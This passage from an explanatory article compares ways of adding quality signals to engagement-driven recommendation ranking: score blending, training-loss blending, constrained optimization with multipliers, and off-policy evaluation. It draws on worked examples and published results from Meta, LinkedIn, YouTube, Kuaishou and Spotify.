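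In a 14-day A/B test, the blend noticeably reduced complaints but barely changed how often people used the app. Reports of content fell by 1.36% and "not interested" responses by 2.6%, while sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error of 0.026. *Retentive Relevance* also found that the survey answers shared little information with any engagement signal. But the formula uses predicted answers, which are based partly on engagement predictions and so probably overlap with engagement more than the real answers do.

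### Posts that never reach the formula

A quality weight in the ranking formula affects only posts that the retrieval stage has already found. From accounts a user doesn't follow, X retrieves posts that resemble what the user has engaged with before, so an excellent post about a subject the user has never clicked on may never be retrieved. Raising its quality score would then have no effect, because the system wouldn't compute a final score for it.

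Suppose retrieval returns only A, B, C and E from the six posts. Even with all the weight on quality, users would see C, E and B, with total engagement of 2.00 and total quality of 1.30. With all six posts available, a quality weight of only 0.3 does better on both measures, with total engagement of 2.15 and total quality of 1.70.

Interleaving avoids this bottleneck because the curated pool is its own source of posts, but blending needs a change to retrieval. For Reels, Meta used survey predictions to rebuild each user's interest profile, so that the system looks for different videos, and trained retrieval models to imitate the survey model's scores. Meta reports that these two changes and the new term in the final formula all improved retention, but it doesn't give separate results for them, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from retrieval. The version of blending in *Retentive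 Relevance* works only at the final stage.

### Blending while the model trains

Engineers can also introduce quality before any ranking takes place, while they train the model. Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. A blended loss has the same shape as the blended score:

L = (1 − λ)L_engagement + λL_quality

Each training step calculates a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model would alter the loss fastest, and uses it to reduce the loss. When quality and engagement conflict, their gradients point in opposite directions. If both gradients have a magnitude of 5 and λ is 0.1, engagement contributes 4.5 and quality 0.5, leaving a net gradient of 4 toward engagement. The quality term still has some effect in principle on where training settles, but the engagement gradient varies randomly between batches of data, and this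 variation can easily be larger than the quality term's contribution.

Scarce labels make the problem worse. Suppose a loss adds up errors over a million clicks and a thousand survey answers. With λ = 0.1, the designer meant to weight quality and engagement 1 to 9, but the sums weight them about 1 to 9,000. Averaging each part before combining them fixes this, though the quality part then relies heavily on relatively few answers.

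A test on DoorDash's product search compares the two places to blend. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Relevance and Engagement in Multi-Task Ranking for E-Commerce*, built a model that predicts clicks, cart additions, purchases and relevance, meaning how well a product matches the search. They collected about 600,000 human judgments of relevance, corrected some with larger language models, and trained a small language model on the corrected set to label more than 100 million pairs of searches and products. Relevance is narrower than a post's worth to society, but it is also a judgment about the item that engagement may contradict, for example when a cheap, popular product attracts clicks on a search it doesn't fit.

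A model trained only on engagement scored 0.812 on NDCG, a standard measure of how well the top ten products are ordered, which reaches 1 when the most relevant come first. Training the same model to predict relevance as well, but leaving that prediction out of the ranking formula, raised the score only to 0.823. Including the prediction in the formula raised it to 0.962. When the prediction was left out, relevance could affect the results only through the parts of the network it shared with the engagement tasks, and that effect was evidently weak.

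The comparison somewhat exaggerates what a blend achieves. The relevance score of 0.962 appears to come from sorting products by the relevance prediction alone, so it is closer to the highest score a blend could reach than to what a modest weight would produce. The comparison is still good evidence that training a model to predict quality doesn't make its ranking use that prediction.

Serving-time weights are also easier to control. A company can change one within hours, test several at once and reverse a mistake, whereas changing the loss requires retraining the model. A serving-time weight also leaves the engagement predictor unchanged, at least until the company retrains it on logs from the new feed. Blending in training is still useful for retrieval, where the system searches too many posts to run an elaborate formula on each. Meta, for example, trains its retrieval models on survey predictions.

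### Why a small weight can be cheap

Chen and colleagues report that modest relevance weights substantially improved relevance with very little loss of engagement. There is a mathematical reason to expect this. Dividing the additive formula by 1 − w leaves the order of posts unchanged and gives e + εq, where ε = w/(1 − w). When w is small, ε is almost equal to w.

In every feed, the last post to make the cut competes with one that just missed it. Suppose the excluded post is better in quality by Δ and worse in engagement by a gap g. The blend swaps them only when g is less than εΔ, so a small weight changes only near-ties. If the gaps are spread evenly near zero across many feeds, the number of swaps is proportional to ε. Each swap gains the same quality, Δ, so the total gain is also proportional to ε. But the engagement lost in a swap ranges from zero to εΔ and averages εΔ/2. The total loss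 is the number of swaps times this average, which is proportional to ε²/2:

quality gained ≈ kε

engagement lost ≈ kε²/2

The constant k depends on how common near-ties are and how much the tied posts differ in quality. Suppose there are a million feeds. In half of them, the excluded post is 0.4 higher in quality, and the engagement gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5.

| ε | Feeds changed | Quality gained | Engagement lost |
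|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20,000 | 8,000 | 200 |
| 0.10 | 40,000 | 16,000 | 800 |
| 0.15 | 60,000 | 24,000 | 1,800 |

The same result holds for any ranking system with a continuously adjustable setting θ. Let E(θ) be total engagement and Q(θ) total quality. At the engagement maximum the slope E′ is zero, so changing θ by a small amount δ lowers engagement by |E″|δ²/2, while quality changes by Q′δ. Maximizing E + εQ gives δ = εQ′/|E″|. Substituting this δ gives the two formulas above, with k = Q′²/|E″|.

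The argument assumes that the tradeoff is smooth and that the system starts at its engagement optimum. The tradeoff isn't smooth for a single feed, since the six posts don't change until the weight reaches 0.25. Across millions of feeds, each drawn from thousands of candidates, near-ties should be common and the jumps should average out. The jumps are less likely to average out for someone who follows a dozen accounts and has few posts to choose from. The argument also doesn't cover large interventions such as halving a score. Facebook's results are consistent with this limit. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that strongly demoting posts users would call "bad for the world" made people open the app less often, while a weaker demotion applied to more posts did not.

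The assumption about the optimum is more doubtful, because a ranker maximizes predicted engagement and its predictions are imperfect. If a quality score contains information that the predictions lack, adding it can raise actual engagement. That must have happened at Meta, where total engagement rose by 5.2%, and probably at DoorDash, where a three-week A/B test of the new model found 1.16% more additions to the cart and 1.10% more purchases. Neither system can have been at its true maximum. These results are encouraging, but both signals measure whether users get what they were looking for or are interested in. A signal that favors reliable news over enjoyable rumors is less likely to make up for any engagement it loses, and companies are more likely to publish successful launches.

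Adding a small quality weight can also reduce engagement more than expected, because most large platforms already give quality some weight. They have moved away from the engagement optimum and made the improvements that lose the least engagement. In the table, raising the weight from 0 to 0.05 gains 8,000 units of quality and loses 200 units of engagement, while raising it from 0.10 to 0.15 gains another 8,000 and loses 1,000. For the same reason, ten teams that each add a weight of 0.05 in favor of the same posts together reduce engagement by about a hundred times as much as one team would. Anyone proposing a small increase therefore needs to know the current weight.

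Even where both assumptions hold, a small weight loses little engagement because it changes few feeds. In the example, a weight of 0.05 leaves 98% of feeds unchanged.

### Choosing the weights

In practice, employees choose the weights, using A/B tests, user surveys and their own judgment, and they can't afford to test every combination. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, propose a rule for narrowing the search. They start with two items, one of which the user would value more on reflection. A signal's value-faithfulness, VF, is how much higher it is on average for the better item. Its noise is the variance σ² of the prediction error. If the errors are independent, the weights most likely to put the better item first are:

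w_j ∝ VF_j / σ_j²

A faithful signal shouldn't automatically get a large weight. Suppose the prediction of a like has a faithfulness of 0.4 and a variance of 0.04, while a survey prediction has 0.6 and 0.30. The ratios of faithfulness to variance are 10 and 2, so the like should get five times the survey's weight, even though the survey is more faithful. More survey answers would reduce the variance and justify a larger weight, so this is a better argument for paying for more surveys than for raising w.

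The model also covers producers who manipulate the signals, for example with clickbait headlines. Since manipulation is equally hard for both producers, they put in the same effort and its effects cancel out, so the best weights for users don't depend on how easily a signal can be manipulated. The producers would still prefer signals that are hard to manipulate, because they would waste less effort. The result for users may not hold if one producer can manipulate signals more easily than the other, or if the effort also improves the item.

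Milli and colleagues tested the rule on data from about 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. They treated a "love" reaction as the mark of value and estimated the faithfulness of the other reactions by their correlation with it. For each month of 2017, they ranked the widely viewed links using weights calculated from the month before. Their rule produced more user value than weights based on faithfulness alone, and more than Facebook's own weights. The top links also contained less misinformation and came from better news sites, although the rule wasn't designed to achieve either. But nobody saw the reranked links, the ranking was the same for all users, and the measure of value is valid only if people react with "love" to what is good for them.

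From 2017, Facebook counted an emoji reaction as worth five likes, on the theory that posts with many reactions keep people engaged, according to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. Its data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. When the company set the weight on anger to zero, users got less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity didn't change, Nieman Lab reports. Facebook did this without adding a quality signal, so before giving quality a weight, a platform might check whether one of its engagement weights is causing harm without increasing engagement.

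Milli and colleagues' rule defines value as value to the user, so it can't determine how much weight to give a signal that serves society more than the individual user, and someone has to choose. Facebook, for example, gives news publishers secret "news ecosystem quality" scores, which rate their journalism and normally play a minor part in ranking. Several days after the November 2020 US presidential election, as false claims of fraud spread, employees proposed giving the scores more weight, and Mark Zuckerberg agreed. According to Roose and colleagues, employees said that CNN, The New York Times and NPR became much more visible, while highly partisan pages such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats became less visible.

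The episode suggests that giving an existing signal more weight can change a very large feed within days. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect was, because the account comes from employees, gives no figures and covers a week when many people would have turned to major news outlets anyway. The scores apply to publishers rather than individual articles, so a careless story from a respected newspaper would have gained as much as a careful one. Some employees asked to keep the "nicer news feed", although nobody knew how it would affect the time people spent on Facebook. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of cleaning up the platform, said there had never been a plan to make the changes permanent.

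## Constrained optimization: setting a floor for quality or for engagement

With score blending, a company picks a weight and then finds out how much quality it has gained and how much engagement it has lost. Constrained optimization reverses this. The company picks a result, such as a minimum level of quality, and the system looks for the most engaging feed that reaches it:

maximize E(x) subject to Q(x) ≥ c

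Here x is the feed, E(x) is its total predicted engagement, Q(x) is its total quality, and c is the floor. In the six-post example users see three posts, so a floor of 0.50 on average quality is the same as a floor of 1.50 on total quality. Of the 20 possible feeds, some meet this floor, and the one with the most predicted engagement among them shows A, C and D. Its engagement is 2.15 and its total quality is 1.70, which is above the floor. The feed with A, D and E meets the floor exactly, but its engagement is only 1.95.

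### The multiplier as a price

A real ranker has thousands of candidates and can't compare every combination. The standard shortcut is to fold the constraint into the objective, which gives a formula called the Lagrangian:

L(x, λ) = E(x) + λ(Q(x) − c)

The multiplier λ, which is zero or positive, is added to the total for each unit of quality above the floor and subtracted for each unit below it. The term λc is the same for every feed, so sorting posts by e + λq gives the feed with the highest total. This is a blended score with λ = w/(1 − w), so the quality weight of 0.294 at which D overtook B corresponds to a multiplier of about 0.417.

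The multiplier is also a shadow price, the engagement given up for one more unit of required quality. Suppose the platform shows the six posts to many users and requires only that total quality average at least c across all their feeds. It can start with A, B and C in every feed and switch some feeds to A, C and D. Each switch gains 0.60 of quality and loses 0.25 of engagement, so the platform gives up 0.25/0.60, or about 0.417, of engagement per unit of quality. Raising the floor from 1.40 to 1.50 therefore lowers average engagement by about 0.042 per feed.

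Once the floor passes 1.70, every feed has already switched, and the next improvement is to replace A with F. This loses 0.60 of engagement and gains 0.75 of quality, or 0.80 of engagement lost per unit of quality. If the floor is below 1.10, no engagement is lost, because ranking by engagement alone meets it. Managers who find it hard to judge whether 0.294 is a large weight can at least see that each unit of quality now requires giving up twice as much engagement.

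### Adjusting the multiplier as results come in

Nobody knows the right multiplier in advance, and it changes as posts and users change. A system can find it by trial and error. After each period, it compares the average quality it delivered, Q̄, with the floor:

new λ = max(0, λ + η(c − Q̄))

The step size η controls how fast the multiplier λ moves. The multiplier goes up if quality was below the floor and down if it was above. *DuaLip-GPU Technical Report* (Dexter, Rahmattalabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a solver at LinkedIn that likewise uses the amount by which a constraint is missed to set the direction in which its multiplier moves.

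With a floor of 1.40 and a step size of 0.5, the six-post feed develops like this:

| Period | Multiplier | Posts shown | Total quality | Change in multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A, B, C | 1.10 | +0.15 |
| 2 | 0.15 | A, B, C | 1.10 | +0.15 |
| 3 | 0.30 | A, B, C | 1.10 | +0.15 |
| 4 | 0.45 | A, C, D | 1.70 | −0.15 |
| 5 | 0.30 | A, B, C | 1.10 | +0.15 |
| 6 | 0.45 | A, C, D | 1.70 | −0.15 |

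From the third period on, the system alternates between two feeds, and quality averages exactly 1.40. With smaller steps and more varied feeds, the multiplier would stay near 0.417 instead of jumping above and below it.

The multiplier also reflects past shortfalls, because each miss raises it by η times the shortfall. The total shortfall so far therefore can't exceed λ/η, which in the table is 0.45/0.5, or 0.90. After 100 periods, average quality must be at least 1.391, even though the first three periods missed the floor.

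Automatic adjustment saves engineers from having to reset the weight whenever a new model changes the scale of the engagement scores. If the scores double, quality drops below the floor and the multiplier rises until it has roughly doubled. When YouTube used fixed weights, its engineers often had to search for new ones after changing the model. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes the replacement, which maximizes a measure of long-term user satisfaction while keeping secondary objectives above set levels, and recalculates the weights as it trains. The same change to the model's architecture moved a secondary objective by 13.15% under fixed weights and by 1.46% under the constraint. This is a single example, and YouTube doesn't name the objective, but the difference is large.

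YouTube constrains the correlation between the combined ranking score and the results that users actually produce, measured on videos the system has promoted at random. Engineers can calculate this correlation from logs before the new weights go live, but keeping it steady doesn't guarantee that the secondary objective's total will stay steady.

### A floor for every feed or for the average

If the platform requires total quality of at least 1.40 in every feed, the best choice is now A, B and D, with engagement of 2.25 and quality of 1.40. No linear blend can produce this feed, because ranking D above C requires a multiplier above 1/2, while ranking B above C requires one below 1/3.

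If the floor applies only to the average, the platform can do slightly better. Alternating between A, B, C and A, C, D gives the same average quality, 1.40, with average engagement of 2.275. The two kinds of floor compare as follows:

| Floor on total quality | Best single feed | Its engagement | Best average engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | A, B, C | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 1.40 | A, B, D | 2.25 | 2.275 |
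| 1.50 | A, C, D | 2.15 | 2.233 |
| 1.70 | A, C, D | 2.15 | 2.15 |
| 1.80 | B, C, D | 2.05 | 2.07 |

A blend can't reach B, C or D either. It can't reach any feed that lies below a mixture of two others, because at least one of those two scores higher at every multiplier.

When the floor applies to each feed, engagement also falls in jumps as the floor rises. Raising the floor from 1.40 to 1.41 lowers engagement by 0.10, and raising it further to 1.70 doesn't lower engagement any more. With thousands of candidates, any post usually has close substitutes, so these jumps should shrink, along with the engagement advantage of averaging. The difference for users doesn't shrink in the same way, because a floor on the average lets half the feeds stay at 1.10, and they could be the same people's feeds every day.

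A platform that wants every feed to qualify has to score whole feeds rather than separate posts. One method is to subtract a penalty for any shortfall in quality, for example twice the amount by which the feed's total falls below 1.40. The feed A, B and C then scores 2.40 − 0.60, or 1.80, while A, C and D stays at 2.15 and A, B and D scores highest, at 2.25. In *Ranking with Multiple Objectives*, Devanur and Gopi study a general class of such problems. The ranker adds up each objective over the list, giving each position its own weight, and maximizes a concave function of the totals, meaning that extra units of an objective never become more valuable as its total grows. The shortfall penalty fits this description because extra quality raises the score only until the feed reaches the floor.

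### Which objective gets the floor

A company can also turn the problem around and protect engagement:

maximize Q(x) subject to E(x) ≥ E₀ − d

E₀ is the engagement of the feed ranked purely by engagement, 2.40 in the example, and d is the loss of engagement the platform will accept. With d = 0.25, the best feed is A, C and D, the same one that a quality floor of 1.50 selects. With a limit of 10%, or d = 0.24, the best feed is A, B and D, because A, C and D loses 0.25, which is 0.01 over the limit.

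Both versions can select the same feed, but when conditions change, the floor protects one objective while the other falls. Suppose users lose interest in D and its predicted engagement falls from 0.55 to 0.40. Under the quality floor of 1.50, the platform still shows A, C and D, so quality stays at 1.70 and engagement drops from 2.15 to 2.00. Under the engagement floor of 2.15, the platform has to go back to A, B and C, and quality drops from 1.70 to 1.10.

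The choice of floor also affects how gains are split between quality and engagement. If D's predicted engagement instead rises to 0.85, the platform with the quality floor keeps quality at 1.70 while engagement reaches 2.45. The platform with the engagement floor switches to B, C and D, which raises quality to 1.80 and engagement to 2.35. A quality floor is safer when predicted engagement falls, but it doesn't reward quality above the minimum. Anyone who negotiates for one should expect the minimum to become the normal level, and should ask for regular increases.

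Companies have practical reasons for choosing which objective to constrain. According to KDnuggets' *Autotuning for Multi-Objective Optimization on LinkedIn's Feed Ranking*, LinkedIn decided to hold "passive" consumption constant when it tuned its feed to encourage conversation, partly because infrequent visitors are more likely to read without taking part. A launch test that blocks any change that reduces engagement too much is an informal constraint of the same kind.

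*Personalizing Marketplace Policies with Competing Objectives and Constrained Experiments* (Wu and Yan, 2026) describes a formal engagement constraint in a job marketplace run by LinkedIn staff. The system limits how much free service a job listing gets before the employer has to pay for promotion. Tighter limits bring in more paying employers but may leave job seekers with fewer listings they want. The system maximizes an employer-side target, based on paid conversions, while allowing job seekers' engagement to fall by no more than δ. The target is commercial and includes no quality signal, but the optimization has the same structure as the reversed problem.

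The company first considered weighting the two objectives, but getting the teams representing employers and job seekers to agree on the weights proved infeasible. Instead, business stakeholders set a limit, δ, on the acceptable loss, and the teams could work with that. This is an advantage of constraints, although choosing δ still means deciding how much of one objective to give up for the other, only less visibly.

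The system then groups job listings by their likely response. Listings with the largest expected gain in the target get the tightest limits. Among listings with little to gain, those most likely to lose job seekers' engagement get looser limits than before. Wu and Yan also tried calculating the best policy exactly with a Lagrangian. Their simpler ranking method captured about 8% less gain than the Lagrangian method, but changed its decisions less than half as often when they added random noise to the estimates.

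After launch, the target rose by about 90% of the predicted amount, and job seekers' engagement stayed within the limit. The company doesn't publish δ or the size of the gain, so outsiders can't tell how strict the limit was. The results are also short-term, and a holdout lasting several months is still running. An optimizer will normally use all the loss it is allowed, and the policy that Wu and Yan recommended was right at the engagement limit. A more cautious policy stayed well within the limit but produced a smaller gain.

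### From Yahoo's front page to LinkedIn and Kuaishou

Constrained optimization of recommendations grew out of work at Yahoo, whose front page sent readers to its news, finance and entertainment sites. In a set of slides, Agarwal (2011) compares two articles. Readers click on the first article 5% of the time, and each click is worth 5 units of later value, such as reading time or revenue. They click on the second article 4.9% of the time, and each click is worth 10 units. Over 1,000 visits, promoting the second article instead of the first loses one click out of 50 but raises the total value from 250 to 490.

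*Click shaping to optimize multiple objectives* (2011) turned this idea into a constrained optimization problem covering clicks and what happens after them. Yahoo's version divided users into segments, calculated how often to show each article to each segment, and was meant to recalculate every ten minutes. Segments are crude because everyone in one gets the same mix. *Personalized click shaping through lagrangian duality for online recommendation* (2012) used Lagrange multipliers to choose articles for individuals, which significantly outperformed the segment approach while balancing the objectives equally well. Both papers used logged data rather than testing on live users.

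LinkedIn tested constrained optimization on its live homepage, which in 2014 had one prominent slot for a promotional widget. The widget might invite users to import their address book, endorse a colleague's skills or look at schools. *Constrained Optimization for Homepage Relevance* (Agarwal, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2015) describes the system that replaced the hand-written rules for choosing the widget. It maximized clicks while giving each widget a minimum number of impressions, based on what the old rules had given it. The researchers had asked managers for the relative value of a click on each widget, but managers found it easier to say how much traffic each one should get.

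Such a system has a huge number of decisions to make, one for each pair of user and widget, but only one multiplier per floor. LinkedIn estimated the multipliers offline by averaging results from 100 random samples of 300 observations each. When a user arrived, the system combined the stored multipliers with that user's predicted click rates to pick a widget immediately. In a ten-day test on active users, total clicks rose by 54.8% compared with the old rules. A second version, which also set minimum numbers of clicks, raised them by 63.4%. The old rules gave everyone the same priority order, so much of the gain probably came from personalization rather than the constraints.

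Basu, Saha and Chatterjee (2016) further developed the division between offline multipliers and online choices, and LinkedIn has kept building larger solvers. *First-Order Methods for Linear Programming* (2024) reports that LinkedIn's ECLIPSE system handled problems with a trillion decision variables. *Efficient Vertex-Oriented Polytopic Projection for Web-scale Applications* (2021) reports that its successor, DuaLip, made one of the main calculations six to eight times faster. The 2026 GPU version is at least ten times faster again overall. The solvers allocate notifications and emails, match ads to users and help promote inactive members. Most of their constraints are budgets and caps on how often a user sees something, but a quality floor has the same mathematical form.

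*Large-Scale Regularized Matching on GPU Clusters* (Rahmattalabi, Dexter and colleagues, 2026) points out another difficulty besides speed, which is that small changes in the data can produce large changes in the solution from one run to the next. In the six-post example, B and D have equal scores at a multiplier of 0.417, so moving the multiplier from 0.40 to 0.43 switches every user from B to D.

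LinkedIn's remedy is to add a small quadratic penalty that discourages all-or-nothing choices. If x is the share of users who see D instead of B, and Δ is D's lead over B in the combined score, the penalty gives:

x = ½ + Δ/(2γ), kept between 0 and 1

The constant γ sets the strength of the penalty. With γ = 0.1, raising the multiplier from 0.40 to 0.43 moves D's share from 45% to 54%. This stability means that some users get the post with the slightly lower score, but also that a curated health post, for example, doesn't suddenly lose its audience because of a small change in the click predictions.

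Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, has applied constraints to reinforcement learning, which trains a system on the results of a sequence of choices. A system trained this way can account for how one video affects the rest of a session. *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Xue and colleagues, 2023) states the problem as maximizing total watch time while keeping likes, shares, comments and similar interactions above set minimums. Developers can use the same form of constraint in chatbot training.

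The system that Kuaishou launched follows that description only loosely. Engineers first train one recommendation policy to maximize interactions, then train a second to maximize watch time, with a penalty for moving too far from the first. They don't adjust the multipliers to meet particular minimums, and they use the same value for every constraint, because searching for the best combination would take too long. In a live test against the app's standard ranker, watch time rose by 0.379%, shares by 3.376% and downloads by 1.733%, while comments fell by 0.619%. A simpler method, which added interactions to watch time with a fixed multiplier, raised watch time by 0.309% but reduced shares by 0.707% and comments by 1.313%.

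The results favor the new method, but the test lasted only one day, and the fall in comments shows that a soft constraint doesn't guarantee its target will be met. In offline tests, Cai and colleagues raised the constraint's multiplier from 0.00001 to 0.1. Interactions improved until the multiplier reached 0.0001, then got worse, apparently because too strong a constraint interfered with learning. Kuaishou has shown that a platform can protect a rare user action from a common one, which would help with a scarce quality signal such as survey answers. But every objective in this system is a form of engagement, so Kuaishou hasn't tried the method on a quality signal here.

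### How floors fail

Some floors are impossible to meet. The three highest-quality posts in the example have a total quality of 2.45, so no selection can meet a floor of 2.50. The multiplier would keep rising, the ranker would show C, D and F, and engagement would fall to 1.55. At a step size of 0.5, the multiplier would grow by at least 0.025 per period, or at least 25 over 1,000 periods. If better posts then made the floor achievable, the ranker would still ignore engagement until the multiplier came back down.

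An earlier stage of the system can also make a floor impossible to meet. If retrieval misses D and F, no multiplier can meet a floor of 1.40. LinkedIn had a similar problem with two widgets that often had no content to display. The system also limited how often each user could see a widget, and the solver took neither fact into account. In the version with click floors, clicks on these two widgets fell by 10% and 61%, although their floors were supposed to prevent large losses.

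The usual protection is a cap on the multiplier, which limits how much engagement the system will give up for each unit of quality. If meeting the floor would require giving up more, the system can miss it. *FAIRGate* (Jain, Ayiku and Fletcher, 2026) proposes a more transparent procedure for floors on individual lists. When a list of film recommendations misses a floor, the experimental system tries to fix it, for example by adding less popular films, without reducing the list's usefulness by more than a set fraction. If that isn't possible, the system relaxes a lower-priority rule or leaves the list alone, and it records the reason. An auditor could use such a log to count how often a platform missed its own floor.

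A system can also meet a floor in a way that defeats the floor's purpose. LinkedIn required a minimum number of impressions for a widget that few people clicked on. The system delivered them, but the widget's click rate fell by 13%. Agarwal and colleagues found that the system was showing the widget mostly to less engaged users, who seldom clicked on anything, and showing more engaged users the popular widgets instead.

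An impression floor adds the same bonus to a widget's score for every user, while a click floor multiplies the widget's predicted click rate. Suppose an engaged user has a 10% chance of clicking on a popular widget and a 4% chance of clicking on an unpopular one, while a less engaged user has chances of 2% and 0.8%. An impression bonus of 0.03 raises the unpopular widget's scores to 0.07 and 0.038, so it wins only with the less engaged user. A click floor that triples the predicted rate raises the scores to 0.12 and 0.024, so the unpopular widget wins with both users. When LinkedIn added click floors, the widget's click rate rose to 24% above its level under the old rules, and its total clicks rose by 35%.

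A quality floor allows the same maneuver. A platform could meet a minimum for public health videos by showing them to people who swipe past everything. It might even meet a floor without changing any feeds. If half its users follow the news and already get feeds with total quality of 1.70, while the other half get 1.10, the average already meets a floor of 1.40. A floor on the average is efficient if the goal is to raise total quality with the least loss of engagement. To improve the worst feeds, the platform has to apply the floor to each group separately, which will reduce engagement more.

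How much a floor hurts users depends on how much their tastes differ. *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations* (Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg, 2024) analyzes floors that guarantee every item some minimum benefit from being recommended. If half the users prefer one item and half prefer another, each group can be shown its favorite and both items get an audience, so the floor doesn't make users worse off. If everyone prefers the same item, users lose out whenever the other is recommended to meet the floor. The researchers also built a prototype recommender for new scientific papers and found that the tradeoff was steeper among users with similar interests.

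They also identify a risk for users whose tastes the platform doesn't know. In the worst case, the system gives these users the items that people like least, since it has no evidence that they would mind. In the trial, poor estimates harmed these users considerably, but the floors didn't increase that harm on average. A platform with a quality floor should still check what new users see.

Adding the same amount to every post's quality score doesn't affect a blend, but it does affect a floor. If a classifier scores every post 0.05 too high, a blend still ranks the posts in the same order, because the ranking depends only on differences between scores. A minimum average of 0.50, however, becomes a true minimum of 0.45. In an extreme case, the cautious classifier from the blending example rates every post between 0.5 and 0.6, so every possible feed meets a floor of 0.50 and the floor has no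 effect. A company can therefore loosen its quality floor by updating its classifier, without announcing a policy change or even noticing.

Even with a well-calibrated classifier, a platform tends to fall below its quality floor. A ranker that sorts by e + λq disproportionately picks posts whose quality the classifier overestimates, so the posts users see are worse on average than their scores indicate. This gap should widen as the multiplier λ rises. To correct for it, the platform could have people rate a random sample of the posts it showed, and use their average rating instead of the classifier's average score when it updates λ.

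## Measuring the effect against what would have happened otherwise

The effect of a quality signal is the difference between what users do when the system uses it and what the same users would have done over the same period without it, but nobody can observe both. Comparing the weeks before and after a launch, such as Facebook's ranking change after the 2020 election, also includes the effects of everything else that changed.

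In the usual notation, a ranking rule π, often called a policy, picks item a in circumstances x with probability π(a|x), and the user then produces an outcome Y, such as a click. V(π) is the average outcome if every user gets that rule. The effect of replacing the old rule π′ is:

effect = V(π) − V(π′)

The outcome Y can also be a survey answer or a rating of what the user saw. If Y is a click, the comparison measures only how much adding the signal reduces engagement.

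The cheapest method estimates both values from logs that the company already has. Launch tests and long holdouts compare the two rules on live users. Simulated users are mainly an option for outsiders, who can't run the other three methods. According to *Recommender Systems* (2023), companies use offline evaluation to shortlist a few changes and then test those on live traffic, typically for weeks. An inaccurate offline estimate can therefore lead a company to reject a good change before any user sees it.

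### Estimating a new rule from old logs

Suppose a news app fills one place on its page at random, with a curated item 5% of the time and an ordinary one 95% of the time. Its editors want to know what would happen if the curated item appeared 20% of the time. The app has logged 1,000 visits:

| Item | Visits | Clicks | Old share | New share | Weight per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated | 50 | 10 | 5% | 20% | 0.20/0.05 = 4 |
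| Ordinary | 950 | 285 | 95% | 80% | 0.80/0.95 = 0.842 |

The new rule would show the curated item four times as often, so each logged visit with that item counts four times. Visits with the ordinary item count slightly less than once:

estimated click rate = (4 × 10 + 0.842 × 285) / 1,000 = 0.28

The old rule's click rate was 0.295, so the estimated loss is 15 clicks per 1,000 visits. This off-policy estimate uses inverse propensity scoring, which divides by the old rule's probability of choosing each item (the propensity).

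The log contains 1,000 visits, but the estimate depends mostly on the 50 that showed the curated item. With so few visits, the item's true click rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 31%, and near the top of that range it does as well as the ordinary item. Five more clicks on it would have erased the estimated loss. The problem gets worse as the new rule differs more from the old one. To evaluate a rule that always shows the curated item, the analyst would have to count each of the 50 visits 20 times and ignore the other 950.

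Engineers can cap the weights to limit the influence of a few lucky clicks, but this biases the estimate. With a cap of 2, the estimate drops to 0.26, and the error of 0.02 is larger than the effect the editors wanted to measure. *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (2018) warns that estimates of this kind have low bias only under unrealistic conditions.

If the old rule never showed the curated item, no estimate is possible, because the weight would be 0.20 divided by zero and there would be no visits to apply it to. This is a serious limitation for quality signals, which are often meant to promote posts that the ranker buries. A ranker that always shows its highest-scoring posts gives the rest no chance of being shown, so the company has to randomize some of its traffic in advance and record the probabilities. If the app had shown the curated item mainly to keen news readers, their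 20% click rate would probably be too high for everyone else.

Whole feeds are much harder to evaluate from logs than single places. There are about 6 × 10¹⁹ ways to fill ten places in order from 100 posts, so hardly any logged feed will match the one the new rule would have produced. Estimators therefore rely on assumptions about how the items in a list affect one another, for instance that only an item's position determines whether users look at it. In a playlist, though, whether someone skips a song may depend on the songs before it. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Slate Recommendations with Sequential Reward Interactions* (2020) examines that problem and checks several estimators against an A/B test in which a large music service tried four ways of shuffling playlists for six weeks and measured skips and listening time. Comparing estimates with A/B test results is the most direct way to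 find out whether the assumptions are good enough.

Even a perfect estimate of this kind would describe only how people respond to a slightly different page on one visit. Readers who saw curated items four times as often might come to trust them, or learn to skip the spot where they appear. The ranker would also retrain on the new clicks, and the old log has no data on either change.

### Three policies at Spotify

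Mehrotra, McInerney and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Fair Marketplace*, used off-policy estimation for an early direct comparison of ways to add a second objective. The objective was fairness to artists, since a service that recommends only what listeners are most likely to enjoy can leave less popular artists with no audience. The researchers sorted artists into K equal groups by popularity and scored each playlist by how widely it drew on them:

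fairness = √n₁ + √n₂ + … + √n_K

Here n₁ is the number of artists on the playlist from the first group, and so on. A playlist with ten artists from one group scores √10, or about 3.2. One with two artists from each of five groups scores 5√2, or about 7.1. Because of the square root, the first artist from a group adds more than the second.

They then compared three policies, each with a setting β between 0 and 1:

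| Policy | Playlist it recommends |
|---|---|
| Blended | The one with the highest (1 − β) × relevance + β × fairness |
| Probabilistic | The fairest one with probability β, otherwise the most relevant one |
| Constrained | The fairest one whose relevance is at least β |

The first is score blending. The second resembles interleaving, since it leaves the ranker's output unchanged most of the time and overrides it at a set rate. The third is constrained optimization with the floor on relevance. The data covered 400,000 users, 49,000 artists and 5,000 playlists. The researchers reweighted logged recommendations, as in the news app example, to estimate how satisfied users would have been under each policy.

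According to a later survey of fair ranking methods, very few highly relevant playlists were also fair. Choosing playlists by fairness alone reduced estimated satisfaction by 35%, but satisfaction didn't fall significantly until the weight on fairness passed about 20%. At the same value of the parameter β, the constrained policy produced the most satisfaction and the least fairness. The researchers also adapted the policy to each user, giving fairness more influence with listeners who seemed just as happy with fair playlists. This did better than using one balance for everybody, with relatively high fairness and higher satisfaction.

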